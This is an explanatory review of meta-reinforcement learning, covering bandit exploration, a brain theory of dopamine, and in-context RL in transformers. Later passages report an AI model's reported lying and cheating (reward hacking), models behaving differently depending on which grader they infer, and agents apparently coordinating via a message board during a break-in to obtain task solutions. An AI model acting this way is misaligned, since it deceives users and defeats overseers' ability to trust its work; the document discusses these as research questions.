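The optimality argument describes the best weights, but gradient updates may not find them, and exploration is especially easy to miss. Suppose that early in training a network tries B but sometimes misuses the result, leaving B after a payout and staying after a failure. Correct use earns 0.71 per later pull and wrong use earns 0.39, so trying B beats always pulling A only if the network uses the result correctly more than about two-thirds of the time. Below that rate, the outer loop makes the network less likely to try B, and without trying B it can't learn to use the result.

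Norman and Clune (2023) demonstrated this trap in *First-Explore, then Exploit*. One arm of their bandit always gave a reward of 0.5, and the others gave 0 on average, though some gave much more. Over 100 pulls, Thompson sampling earned a total reward of 123.3, while four of five RL-squared networks learned to pull only the safe arm and earned exactly 50. RL-squared did well when the safe arm gave 0, so that exploring sacrificed no reward. In a maze where most of the visible targets carried a penalty, RL-squared and VariBAD both learned to spin on the spot in every run. VariBAD's explicit belief about its task didn't help because its policy never gathered evidence.

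Norman and Clune's remedy is to train two policies, one to explore and one to exploit. The exploring policy earns credit for how much its episodes improve the exploiting policy's next episode, while the exploiting policy maximises its own reward. Combined after training, the two earned 127.7 on the bandit. Norman and Clune warn that the exploring policy has no incentive to avoid damaging mistakes while it gathers information. The Bayes-adaptive policy would take that damage into account.

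Researchers have proved for narrow cases that training will reach a particular inner algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) prove this for a simplified transformer that learns to mimic a teacher's RL updates, provided that training starts close enough to the solution and the training tasks are rich enough.

### When memory runs out

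The optimal policy may also need more memory than the network has. Ortega and colleagues point out that a coin predictor needs only counts of heads and tails, because the order of tosses doesn't matter. Without such regularities, the number of histories a learner must tell apart grows exponentially with the length of the trial. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that saw only the most recent steps of each trial, and performance was much worse with short windows. With longer windows, it nearly reached the optimum on some tasks but levelled off below it on others.

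Limiting a network's capacity can change both the style and the quality of its exploration. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, restricted how much information the weights of an RL-squared network could hold and trained it on ten-pull bandits. The most restricted networks chose noisily, guided by each arm's estimated average reward. With more capacity, the networks' choices resembled Thompson sampling, and the networks with the most capacity also slightly preferred uncertain arms.

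### When the task is unfamiliar

Even a perfectly trained learner is optimal only on average over its training distribution. Suppose B had been the good kind in 1% of training tasks, with 100 pulls per trial. Trying B would gain at most 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 on average and lose at least 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so the optimal policy never tries it. If this learner then meets games in which B is always good, it earns about 60 where 90 was available. It also never gets the evidence that would correct its prior, because only pulling B would produce it.

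Zintgraf and colleagues expect VariBAD to fail on unfamiliar tasks because the encoder will update the belief wrongly and the policy will receive beliefs it never learned to interpret. Bayes-adaptive agents also have no built-in caution about such situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) calls them "ambiguity-neutral", meaning that they act in a new situation as if they knew the odds, and changes the training procedure to produce agents that respond differently when they lack knowledge.

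The obvious remedy is a broader task distribution, but it matters which features of the tasks vary. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a grid in which each cell has its own reward and the agent should find the best cell and stay there. They varied the number of training layouts and the number of reward assignments separately, then gave a variant of RL-squared six attempts at each held-out task. More of either improved generalisation, but the gap between training and test tasks closed only with a diverse mixture of both. Training on few reward functions encourages a network to learn a narrow prior over what can be rewarded. Grigsby and colleagues addressed this by adding reward-free practice on many possible objectives, which let the agent adapt to reward functions outside its training set.

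## The prefrontal cortex as a learned reinforcement learner

In 2018, Wang and colleagues applied the two-loop idea to the brain. They proposed that dopamine, a chemical signal linked to reward, slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions. The activity of the trained prefrontal cortex then works as a second, faster reinforcement learner. If the theory is right, animals are a natural case of meta-RL in which the learner also has drives.

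### The puzzle about dopamine

Dopamine neurons fire more when things go better than expected and less when they go worse. On the standard account, this signal is a reward prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V$ is the animal's estimate of future reward, taken before and after a step that brings reward $r$. A positive error strengthens the connections that produced the latest action. This is model-free learning, which uses no knowledge of how the task works.

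Two findings fit this account badly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex track recent choices and rewards and use them to update values, so the region seems to run a complete RL algorithm of its own. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of a task's structure that a model-free learner shouldn't have.

In one experiment, monkeys had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Only one side gave juice at any time, and the rewarded side switched without warning. Suppose left has been rewarded, so that the values are 1 for left and 0 for right, and then a look to the left brings no juice. A model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers left to 0.9 and leaves right at 0, because it has no new experience of the right side. But when the right target next appeared, the response of the monkeys' dopamine neurons had already changed sharply, as if the monkeys had worked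 out that the right side was now rewarded.

The theory explains both findings by assuming three conditions. First, the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures connected to it form a recurrent network that receives information about recent actions and rewards. Second, dopamine trains this network's connections by model-free RL. Third, the animal faces a series of related tasks. These conditions match those of RL-squared, so the network's activity should come to run its own learning algorithm. The estimate $V$ in the formula comes from this network, so the dopamine signal reflects whatever the network has learned about the task.

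### Simulating the animal experiments

Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on versions of six sets of experiments, froze the weights, and compared the networks with the animals. They looked for the same qualitative patterns and did not tune the networks to fit the data.

In one task, monkeys chose between two targets, and a target became more likely to hold juice the longer they ignored it. The chance was $1-(1-p_0)^{n+1}$, where $p_0$ is the target's baseline and $n$ is the number of rounds since the monkey last chose it. A target with a baseline of 0.1 reaches 47% after five rounds, so even the poorer target is worth choosing occasionally. A good strategy divides choices roughly in proportion to the reward each target yields. The monkeys and the frozen network both did this, and the network did it even at baselines left out of its training. Prefrontal neurons in the monkeys and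 units in the network both encoded the last choice, the last reward and the current value.

In another task, payout probabilities held steady for a while and then switched often. People learned faster in the unstable periods, and brain scans showed that activity in a prefrontal region tracked the instability. The frozen network also learned faster in those periods, and about 37% of its units tracked the instability.

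The network also reproduced the monkeys' inferred values, as its prediction error for the untested target changed right after a switch. However, the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded less to an inferred change than to an experienced one, and the network did not show this difference.

In the two-step task, the frozen network behaved like a model-based learner, as rats and people typically do. The prediction errors of a model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's own prediction errors, while those of a model-free algorithm accounted for almost none. Brain scans had found the same kind of model-based error in people, in an area that receives much of the brain's dopamine. As with the 2016 network, this shows that model-free training can produce the standard signs of model-based learning, but it doesn't establish that the network, or the animals, plan by looking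 ahead.

Harlow's 1949 learning-set task comes closest to requiring a learner to learn something new. Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. After six choices, with the objects' positions shuffled each time, he replaced both objects. At first the monkeys took many choices to settle on the right object. After long practice they needed only one, because the first choice showed them which object covered the food, whether or not they had picked it. Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with pictures on a simulated screen and gave the network raw pixels. The trained network also learned each new pair from a single choice. However, they trained 50 copies of the network, and the published learning curve includes only the 14 that reached the highest performance.

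The last simulation models experiments that interfered directly with dopamine. Rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. When researchers blocked dopamine as the food from one lever arrived, the rats chose that lever less often. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave no food, the rats chose it more often. The standard explanation is that the false signal changed the strength of connections. Wang and colleagues instead gave their network the prediction error as an input, in place of the reward, and altered that input while the weights stayed frozen. The network's preferences shifted similarly. On this account, dopamine trains the connections over many tasks and also gives the inner loop information about the outcome of the last choice.

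In the bandit experiments, the reward the network received was always the same as the reward the task gave. This simulation separated the two, and the network's choices followed the signal it received. That is still not evidence that the network wants the signal, because an agent that wanted only food, and used dopamine as evidence about food, would be misled in the same way.

### Tests in living animals

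In 2023, researchers at the University of California San Diego tested the theory in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice, a prefrontal area that encodes the value of options. A mouse could lick left or right for water, and the side more likely to give water switched every 60 to 80 choices without a cue. Over weeks of training, the mice learned to choose the side that had recently given water more often. The theory predicts that this slow improvement depends on changes in the connections between neurons, while a trained mouse's choice-by-choice adjustment depends on neural activity.

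The researchers used a light-activated protein to block a molecule that neurons need to strengthen connections. When they did this after every choice during 30 training sessions, the five treated mice learned to use their reward history more slowly than five control mice. When they did it in mice that were already experts, they detected no change. Silencing the area's activity before a choice largely removed the influence of past rewards on that choice. This is good evidence that one brain area takes part in both a slow process that depends on changing connections and a fast one that depends on neural activity. However, the treated mice still improved, and the method may have left other kinds of connection change intact.

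Some details fit less well. The influence of past rewards largely returned on the choices after the silenced one. Silencing should have erased the record of past rewards if it existed only in this area's activity, so the record may have been stored elsewhere too. The artificial networks also learned to exploit a rule of the task that the mice did not. Water loaded on a side stayed there until it was collected, which made it worthwhile to check the neglected side.

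*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2022) is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. In the artificial networks, one hidden state both stores the values and determines the next action. If orbitofrontal values contribute only to learning, some other area must turn learned values into choices. Wang and colleagues had modelled the whole prefrontal cortex as a single network, and acknowledged that a fuller theory would have to give different areas different roles. Their second condition is also open to question, since other work links dopamine's prediction errors to learning associations unrelated to value.

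More recent experiments study how animals come to infer a change instead of learning it slowly. In *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) trained mice to associate odours with outcomes, using fixed pairings for one group and changing pairings for a second. This tests the theory's third condition, because only the second group experiences a series of related tasks. In another experiment, mice on a two-option task seemed to anticipate switches before there was evidence for them. This suggests that they had learned how often the task changes, as the theory would predict, but a brain could also learn this without dopamine training a prefrontal network.

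### Does such a learner arise by itself?

Matthew Botvinick, who led neuroscience research at DeepMind and was an author of the 2018 paper, has described the result as a surprise. In an interview, he said that his group began with one learning algorithm and another emerged "out of thin air". This seemed to require only a system with memory and an RL algorithm that trained its weights on a series of similar tasks. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a LessWrong post, presented this as tentative evidence that training often produces mesa-optimisers, meaning learned systems that search for ways to achieve an objective.

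Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the result was "extremely basic RL theory", since the best policy for a bandit with unknown payouts has to learn from past rewards. He accepted that the network runs a learning algorithm in its activations, but he thought readers should not change their minds much because theory already predicted this. He also pointed out that good behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether a network searches through options or has memorised what to do.

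The post's author replied that DeepMind's researchers knew RL well and were surprised anyway, and that it was hard to see how a network could quickly find its way out of mazes without searching. Another commenter suggested that a crude rule, such as usually choosing whichever picture has recently given the most reward, could solve the monkeys' picture task. Gwern answered that the networks appear to track the quantities an ideal Bayesian player would need. Experiments on trained networks' hidden states partly support this answer. They found something close to a belief about the task, but did not settle whether the network searches.

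Shah's argument explains why a learner should appear when the best policy needs one, but it is less informative about how reliably training finds that policy. In Harlow's task, 36 of the 50 networks fell short of the highest performance, although all three of Botvinick's conditions held. In the bandit with a safe arm, most RL-squared networks never learned to explore. So the inner algorithm is "spontaneous" in that nobody has to program it, but the three conditions do not guarantee that it will be a good one.

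### A reward system for life

The analogy with the brain is weaker for the learner's goals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem that starts out largely untrained and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets goals and reward signals. Because the steering subsystem works throughout life, Byrnes prefers to call the learning part a "steered optimizer". In the comments on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, he doubted that a competitive optimiser would appear without anyone programming it.

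Continuing reward can correct a learner that goes wrong. One commenter there noted that dopamine seems to retrain the prefrontal cortex over days, so a strategy that stops earning reward should gradually fade. Others pointed out that the learner partly controls which rewards it encounters. People who join a strict religious community can avoid temptation so thoroughly that no reward reinforces the alternatives. Byrnes gives the example of a hermit writing a book. The hermit once learned that clever phrases win approval, now values them for themselves, and may write for years without any approval to confirm or correct the habit.

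A language model's training normally stops once a company releases the model, which leaves it in a position like the hermit's. Byrnes made this point in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* about reports that OpenAI's o3 model lied and cheated. Many people called this reward hacking, meaning the use of unintended methods to get a high reward. But the reported cases came from ordinary use, where there is no RL reward to get, apart from things like occasional user ratings. The model might have learned to cheat because cheating earned reward in training, but Byrnes noted that nobody had shown this.

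Behaviour learned from reward can persist after release, when the model no longer receives reward. The bandit networks kept adapting with frozen weights, as long as they still received each reward as an input. A deployed language model would need a substitute for that input, such as test results or a user's reaction, to adapt in a similar way. Since no outer loop is running, nothing would correct a habit that no longer served a purpose.

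Another difference is that language models get most of their early behaviour from imitating text. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*, Byrnes (2026) considers this profoundly unlike anything in the brain. RL then adds habits that depend on the kind of grader. He expects models trained with both automatic checks and AI judges to guess from context which kind is grading them and behave accordingly. A model could then act as if it were being graded when it isn't.

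Animals can also acquire new goals throughout life, because experience keeps changing their connections. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a context window cannot replace this. He imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed and then giving it a linear algebra textbook. A person would slowly build up the concepts, but the model has to make sense of the whole book again for each token it produces, using a fixed number of layers. Byrnes thinks this is too few steps to get from matrices to eigenvectors. Notes that the model writes to itself would only add to the text it has to make sense of.

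One commenter replied that the model can feed its conclusions back in as text. A good explanation written earlier could give its first layers a better starting point, and RL could teach it to write such explanations. Nobody has run the experiment. Another commenter, in the discussion of Byrnes's post on loss functions, described a case in which text served as lasting memory. OpenAI's agents shared a message board during the 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, and the commenter argues that the board turned a short-term aim of solving tasks into a longer campaign to obtain the solutions.

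Much of this gap would close if deployed models could keep updating their weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this kind of learning may be closer than most people assume. But the comparison with drives depends on how the weights are updated. Storing new documents in a model's weights gives it a longer memory, while the dopamine system also keeps evaluating what the animal does. Only a model whose weights kept changing in response to reward would be comparable to the animal in this respect.

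## In-context reinforcement learning in transformers and the task diversity it needs

The networks in the 2016 bandit experiments and the brain simulations were recurrent, so they had to store what they learned about a task in a hidden state of fixed size. A transformer keeps the recent past in its context as a sequence, and a mechanism called attention lets it use any earlier entry to compute the next output. Its inner loop consists of adding new experience to the context.

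In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained transformers to do in-context RL using three methods: imitation of an agent's learning process, imitation of the best action, and RL over an enormous range of tasks. Later work uses these systems mainly as baselines and starting points. Their weaknesses raise a question that matters for any argument from broad training: when does training on many tasks produce a general learner rather than a store of memorised solutions?

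### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on records of other agents learning. For each training task, they ran an ordinary RL algorithm from scratch and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones. The transformer then learned to predict each action from the part of the record before it, by minimising

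$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history before it. Reward appears only in the history that the transformer reads, not in the objective.

This kind of imitation can produce a learner because the recorded agent keeps improving. If the context spans several episodes, the actions in it come from a slightly worse version of the agent than the one the transformer has to predict, so predicting well requires inferring how the agent would have improved after those rewards. On a new task, the trained transformer starts with an empty context, acts, adds the results to the context, and tends to do a little better than the behaviour already there.

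The main test was Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent sees only its own coordinates and has 20 steps per episode. In a harder version, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which allows 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of them, yet the transformer performed near-optimally on mostly unseen ones. It matched the final scores of RL-squared on the grid tasks and came within 13% of them in a 3D water maze. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer only on records of experts, which show no improvement for it to imitate, it failed to explore in most tasks.

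The transformer could also learn new tasks from less experience than its teacher had needed when the records kept only every tenth episode, which made the teacher's progress look faster. The teacher's final scores were slightly higher.

Imitating a general algorithm also made the transformer less dependent on regularities in its training tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained on ten-armed bandits with rewards mostly under odd-numbered arms, then tested on bandits with rewards mostly under even-numbered arms. The transformer, which had imitated UCB, did nearly as well as UCB on the test bandits, while RL-squared did well only on bandits like those in training.

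The method is hard to apply to long episodes. The transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a near-optimal algorithm, so a task with thousands of steps per attempt would need a very long context.

### Decision-Pretrained Transformers

In Algorithm Distillation, the transformer copies what a learner did next. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained theirs to predict what an expert would do. The input is a set of recorded steps from one task and a query state, and the label is the best action in that state. The transformer minimises

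$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j} -\log M_\theta\big(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}},\, D_j\big)$$

where $D_j$ is the first $j$ recorded steps and $a^\star$ the best action. The output is a probability for each action being the best one, given the evidence so far.

The resulting model explores, although the objective has no term for exploration. When there is little data, several actions could be the best, so the transformer divides its probability among them. By sampling its actions from these probabilities, it tries different candidates, and its predictions become more certain as the results come in. This is Thompson sampling, which is the optimal solution when a network is trained to copy an expert who knows the task. Lee and colleagues proved this for a slightly modified version of their method, assuming that the network fits its training distribution perfectly. Trained networks only approximate this,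 and similar transformers later failed strict tests for posterior sampling.

On five-armed bandits, the method matched UCB and Thompson sampling. It was also trained on 80 of the 100 possible goals in a 10-by-10 Dark Room and tested on the other 20. Given records of random wandering that had earned an average reward of 1.1 per episode, it earned 61.5. In another experiment, a hidden linear rule linked the payouts of different arms. The transformer nearly matched an algorithm with the rule built in, although the transformer's training data came from Thompson sampling that ignored the rule.

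The method needs someone to supply the best actions during training. Lee and colleagues found that actions from ordinary RL agents could replace them with only a slight loss. The larger limitation is in what the theory guarantees for new tasks. Over $K$ episodes, the expected regret is at most about

$$C\,H^{3/2}\,S\,\sqrt{AK}$$

for tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. Since this grows with the square root of $K$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But $C$ is the largest factor by which any task is more common in testing than it was in training. If a test task never occurred in training, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty, so the theorem leaves open whether the transformer can learn anything outside its training set.

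### The Adaptive Agent

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) tried to train on so many tasks that an unfamiliar one would usually resemble those seen in training. They used XLand, a generator of 3D worlds with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task combines terrain, objects, a goal and a set of rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The agent receives images, its goal, its last action and its last reward, but some or all of the rules may be hidden.

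The training method was RL-squared with a transformer as the memory. Each trial had one to six episodes. (The team uses "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) The main single-agent system trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks.

The frozen agent did better with more attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved over about as many attempts as human players did. In one of these, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. The agent tried different pairs in its early attempts, found the right one, and then carried out the solution more efficiently.

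RL needed help to reach this result. Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, and agents trained on random draws did much worse than agents trained on tasks selected to be at the edge of their ability. The largest network also had to copy a smaller trained network for the first four billion steps. Without this start, it did worse than a network less than a tenth of its size.

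Agents trained on 25 billion tasks outscored agents trained on 200 million. The difference was greater for the larger network, which suggests that larger networks are more prone to overfit a limited pool of tasks. The agent failed on kinds of tasks that were rare in its training, such as using one object as a tool to move another.

These three systems are evidence that a network can adapt within a task, but weaker evidence that it can infer what the task rewards. The Adaptive Agent is told its goal and has to discover how the world works. In Dark Room, the agent has to find out what earns reward, but only the goal's location varies, and the reward appears in the agent's input as soon as it reaches the goal.

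### Memorising, recognising and learning

A network that does well on all its training tasks may have just stored the solutions. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, measured when this happens, using image classification instead of RL. They made each task from a standard set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with a single random matrix and shuffling which label goes with which digit. The transformer saw a series of images from one task, each followed by its correct label, and had to predict the label of the next image.

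Kirsch and colleagues saw three kinds of behaviour as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them, so it was accurate on a familiar task from the first image and gained nothing from further examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which training task it was facing, so its accuracy rose during the sequence, but only on familiar tasks. With at least $2^{13}$ = 8,192 tasks, its accuracy also rose during the sequence on tasks it had never seen. A careless tester could mistake recognition for learning, because in both cases accuracy rises with experience while the weights stay fixed.

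The general learner, though trained only on digits, could also classify pictures of clothing. After seeing 99 labelled examples, it classified the next picture correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for a network that updated its weights after each example. On small colour photographs its accuracy was only 19%, where guessing would give 10%.

Kirsch and colleagues also trained a classifier that saw one image at a time and so could not learn in context. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, as expected if each task took up some storage. A large enough transformer trained on enough tasks had no such limit because it no longer stored each task.

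The transition to general learning could be abrupt, with performance on a plateau for about 35,000 training steps before the loss dropped sharply. More tasks made the plateau longer, and some runs never left it within 50,000 steps. When Kirsch and colleagues made one task more common than the others, the plateau disappeared and the network went from memorising to general learning. A little memorisation early in training seems to help the general learner form.

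### Two ideal predictors

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) studies the switch in a problem where the ideal memoriser and the ideal general learner can both be calculated. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The transformer sees up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers $x$ and an output $y$ that is the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and has to predict each output before seeing it. It is trained on a fixed set of $M$ tasks and tested on new ones.

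With a single weight $w$ instead of eight, the two predictors are easy to write down. The memoriser treats the training tasks $w_1, \ldots, w_M$ as the only possibilities and averages them according to how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_i p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i x_j)^2\Big)$$

The general learner allows any value of $w$, with values near zero more likely at first. Its estimate is ridge regression:

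$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose the training tasks were $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, and the new task has $w = 0.3$. For simplicity, let every example be $x = 1$, $y = 0.3$. After one example, the memoriser estimates 0.83 and the general learner 0.24. After ten, the general learner estimates 0.29, while the memoriser has become more confident in a wrong answer, estimating 1.00, the nearest training task.

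The best policy for a finite set of training tasks is one that has memorised them, so a general learner appears only if training does not reach the optimum. This complicates the argument that the outer loop favours the Bayes-adaptive policy.

Raventós and colleagues found that this happens when there are enough tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved much like the memoriser, and it moved gradually towards ridge regression as the number of tasks rose. The switch was clearest when they trained on more examples per task. This moved the transformer towards the memoriser below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and towards ridge regression above it, even though the memoriser would have had a lower training loss.

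The threshold depended on the network and the problem. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer. Making this model wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can store more. Weight decay, which penalises large network weights, lowered it but hurt performance. The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ for tasks with 8, 16 and 32 weights. This is encouraging for training a general learner, because the threshold only doubled each time the number of weights doubled, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights.

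These counts don't carry over directly to other settings. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, let alone count them. The results also help to explain why transformers trained on only 80 Dark Room goals could find 20 new ones. The tasks differ only in the goal's position on a small grid, and the training goals cover most of it.

### How the ability fades

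A network can acquire in-context learning and then lose it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images and a final one to classify, and three of the eight showed the same character as the final image. The network could therefore copy the label from the context, or memorise it, because each character kept the same label throughout training.

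To see which method the network used, Singh and colleagues randomly relabeled the characters, so that the right answer could be found only from the context. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later fell, even though the training loss kept decreasing. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings did not find the decline because training stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked.

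Deeper networks also lost the ability to learn in context. Training on more kinds of character slowed the decline, as did a moderately uneven mixture of common and rare ones. Penalising large weights worked best and seemed to stop the decline altogether over the period tested. Singh and colleagues suspect that the in-context and memorised methods compete for space inside the network. Wider networks did lose the ability more slowly, which fits this explanation.

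Raventós and colleagues saw a similar reversal below their threshold. The transformer first approached ridge regression, then moved back towards the memoriser. The time before the reversal grew as about $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of training tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it.

Both experiments trained small transformers on prediction problems that the network could also solve by memorising. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, whose training text has many rare items, which should slow the decline in in-context learning. There is less reason to expect fading in a bandit experiment that draws new payout probabilities for every trial, because the network has nothing to memorise. The risk is greatest when training reuses a limited set of tasks for a long time.

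### Randomised worlds

The clearest evidence that RL tasks behave in the same way comes from Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025). In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, they argue that earlier benchmarks varied only superficial features, such as the position of a goal, and kept the underlying rules the same. Their task generator, AnyMDP, randomises both the transitions and the rewards of small MDPs with up to 128 states and five actions. It also makes the most valuable states exponentially hard to reach by random actions, so a learner has to explore deliberately.

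The training method addresses a weakness of earlier imitation methods. A transformer trained on other agents' histories has to act on its own history at test time, and this mismatch can make it fail badly. Wang and colleagues generated histories with seven kinds of policy, from optimal play to ordinary learning algorithms, and labelled every step with the best action. The input also indicated which kind of policy chose each action. In a direct comparison on random MDPs, the resulting system, OmniRL, beat Algorithm Distillation and Decision-Pretrained Transformers by a wide margin. In slides about the work, Wang and colleagues call plain distillation "ineffective" for this purpose and RL-squared effective.

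OmniRL was trained on 512,000 sequences of 12,000 steps each. On new 64-state tasks, it reached 91% of the way from random to optimal play within about 25 episodes. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns each task from scratch, took about 5,100 episodes to reach 84%. OmniRL also reached 92% in the 10-by-10 Dark Room, which was not in its training set. It was weaker elsewhere, reaching 80% on a grid where the agent slips at random, compared with 96% for Q-learning.

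The kind of variety mattered as much as the amount. When Wang and colleagues trained the same system on MDPs from Garnet, an older random generator with easier tasks, it scored only 47% on the 64-state AnyMDP tasks. The Garnet-trained version scored zero on a simulated pendulum, while the AnyMDP-trained version scored between 73% and 92%.

They then varied the number of distinct tasks while keeping the number of training sequences at 128,000. The table shows each network's gain within a task, which is the share of its initial error in predicting the best action that it eliminated through experience.

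| Distinct training tasks | Best gain on new tasks | Steps to an 80% gain, new tasks | Steps to an 80% gain, familiar tasks | Training iterations at best gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | not reached | under 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 38.0% | not reached | not reached | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 3,900 | 2,400 | 72,000 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.8% | 5,100 | 5,200 | 80,000 or more |

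The network went from recognising tasks to learning them somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 training tasks. With 10,000 or fewer, too much training reduced the gain on new tasks while performance on familiar ones kept improving. Singh and colleagues saw the same fading. With 128,000 tasks, the gain on new tasks had not started to fall when training ended.

General learners were also slower to adapt to familiar tasks. The network trained on 100 tasks needed fewer than 1,000 steps to adapt to one of them, while the one trained on 128,000 needed 5,200. A test that allows only a few attempts on tasks close to the training set could therefore rank the memoriser above the general learner. Wang and colleagues recommend judging a learner by its performance after long experience.

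### Newer results

Many recent methods still use small task sets. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trains on 45 versions of each simulated robot task and tests on five more, and *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) keeps the 80 training goals and 20 test goals of the Dark Room experiment. Good scores in these tests show that a network can generalize to similar tasks, but they are little evidence that it can handle new kinds of tasks.

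Larger datasets are becoming available. *XLand-100b* contains complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 grid tasks, enough to try Algorithm Distillation on a far greater variety of tasks than its inventors had. But mixing very different tasks creates other problems. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to uneven reward scales. If one game gives rewards in the thousands and another gives a reward of one, the first can dominate the weight updates.

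A learner trained on a narrow family of tasks can still acquire useful general knowledge about that family. The transformer in *From Memories to Maps* (2025) did better than Q-learning agents given the same data, found shortcuts to the reward, and could infer that an action leading from one place to another has an opposite that leads back. *ICR-RL* (2025) turns RL into a series of regression problems and gives them to a general-purpose regression model that was never trained on RL tasks. Researchers have also begun to meta-train language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains them on games including Minesweeper and tests them on games including Mastermind.

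### Conditions for a general learner

The evidence supports five conditions. Meeting them does not guarantee success, since the bandit networks that never learned to leave the safe arm met all five.

1. Training covers many tasks, and they vary in the ways that new tasks will vary. In the controlled experiments the switch to general learning came at thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, and larger networks or more complex tasks could raise the number.
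2. The network cannot tell the tasks apart at the start. If the first observation identifies the task, the weights can store a solution for each one. Laskin and colleagues chose their environments to rule this out, and the shuffled labels in the experiments by Kirsch and colleagues have the same effect.
3. The input contains feedback, such as a reward, a correct label or an observation that depends on the task. DeepMind's 2016 bandit networks fell to chance when they could not see their rewards.
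4. The network has enough memory for what it learns. Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures and found that the size of the memory predicted performance better than the number of weights. In XLand, a plain recurrent network failed to adapt, while one that could look back at stored memories recovered most of the transformer's performance.
5. The training objective counts later attempts. The Adaptive Agent stopped improving after about 13 attempts when its training trials had at most six, and kept improving for longer when they had up to 24. Extending its memory without adding training attempts did not help. In Algorithm Distillation, which has no reward objective, the improvement recorded in the training histories plays this role.

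## Mapping agentic training of language models onto meta-RL

Agentic RL shares most of its parts with RL-squared, although developers did not design it to produce a model that has learned how to learn. In both, a trainer draws a task, a network with memory acts on it for many steps, and an RL algorithm changes the weights to increase expected reward across the task distribution. To turn RL-squared into agentic RL, a trainer would shorten each trial to one episode, stop showing the network its reward, describe the task at the start, and start from a trained language model instead of random weights.

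| Part | RL-squared | Agentic RL |
|---|---|---|
| Task distribution | Random bandits, mazes or small decision processes | A mix of environments for coding, office work, search and design |
| Outer loop | TRPO or actor-critic | GRPO or a close relative |
| Memory in the inner loop | Hidden state | Context window |
| What the memory spans | A trial of several episodes on one task | Usually a single attempt |
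| Feedback the network sees | Every reward, and each new state | Test output, tool errors, search results, user replies, but usually no score |
| What identifies the task | Experience | Often the prompt |
| Starting weights | Random | Those of a pretrained and fine-tuned language model |

### Tasks, updates and memory

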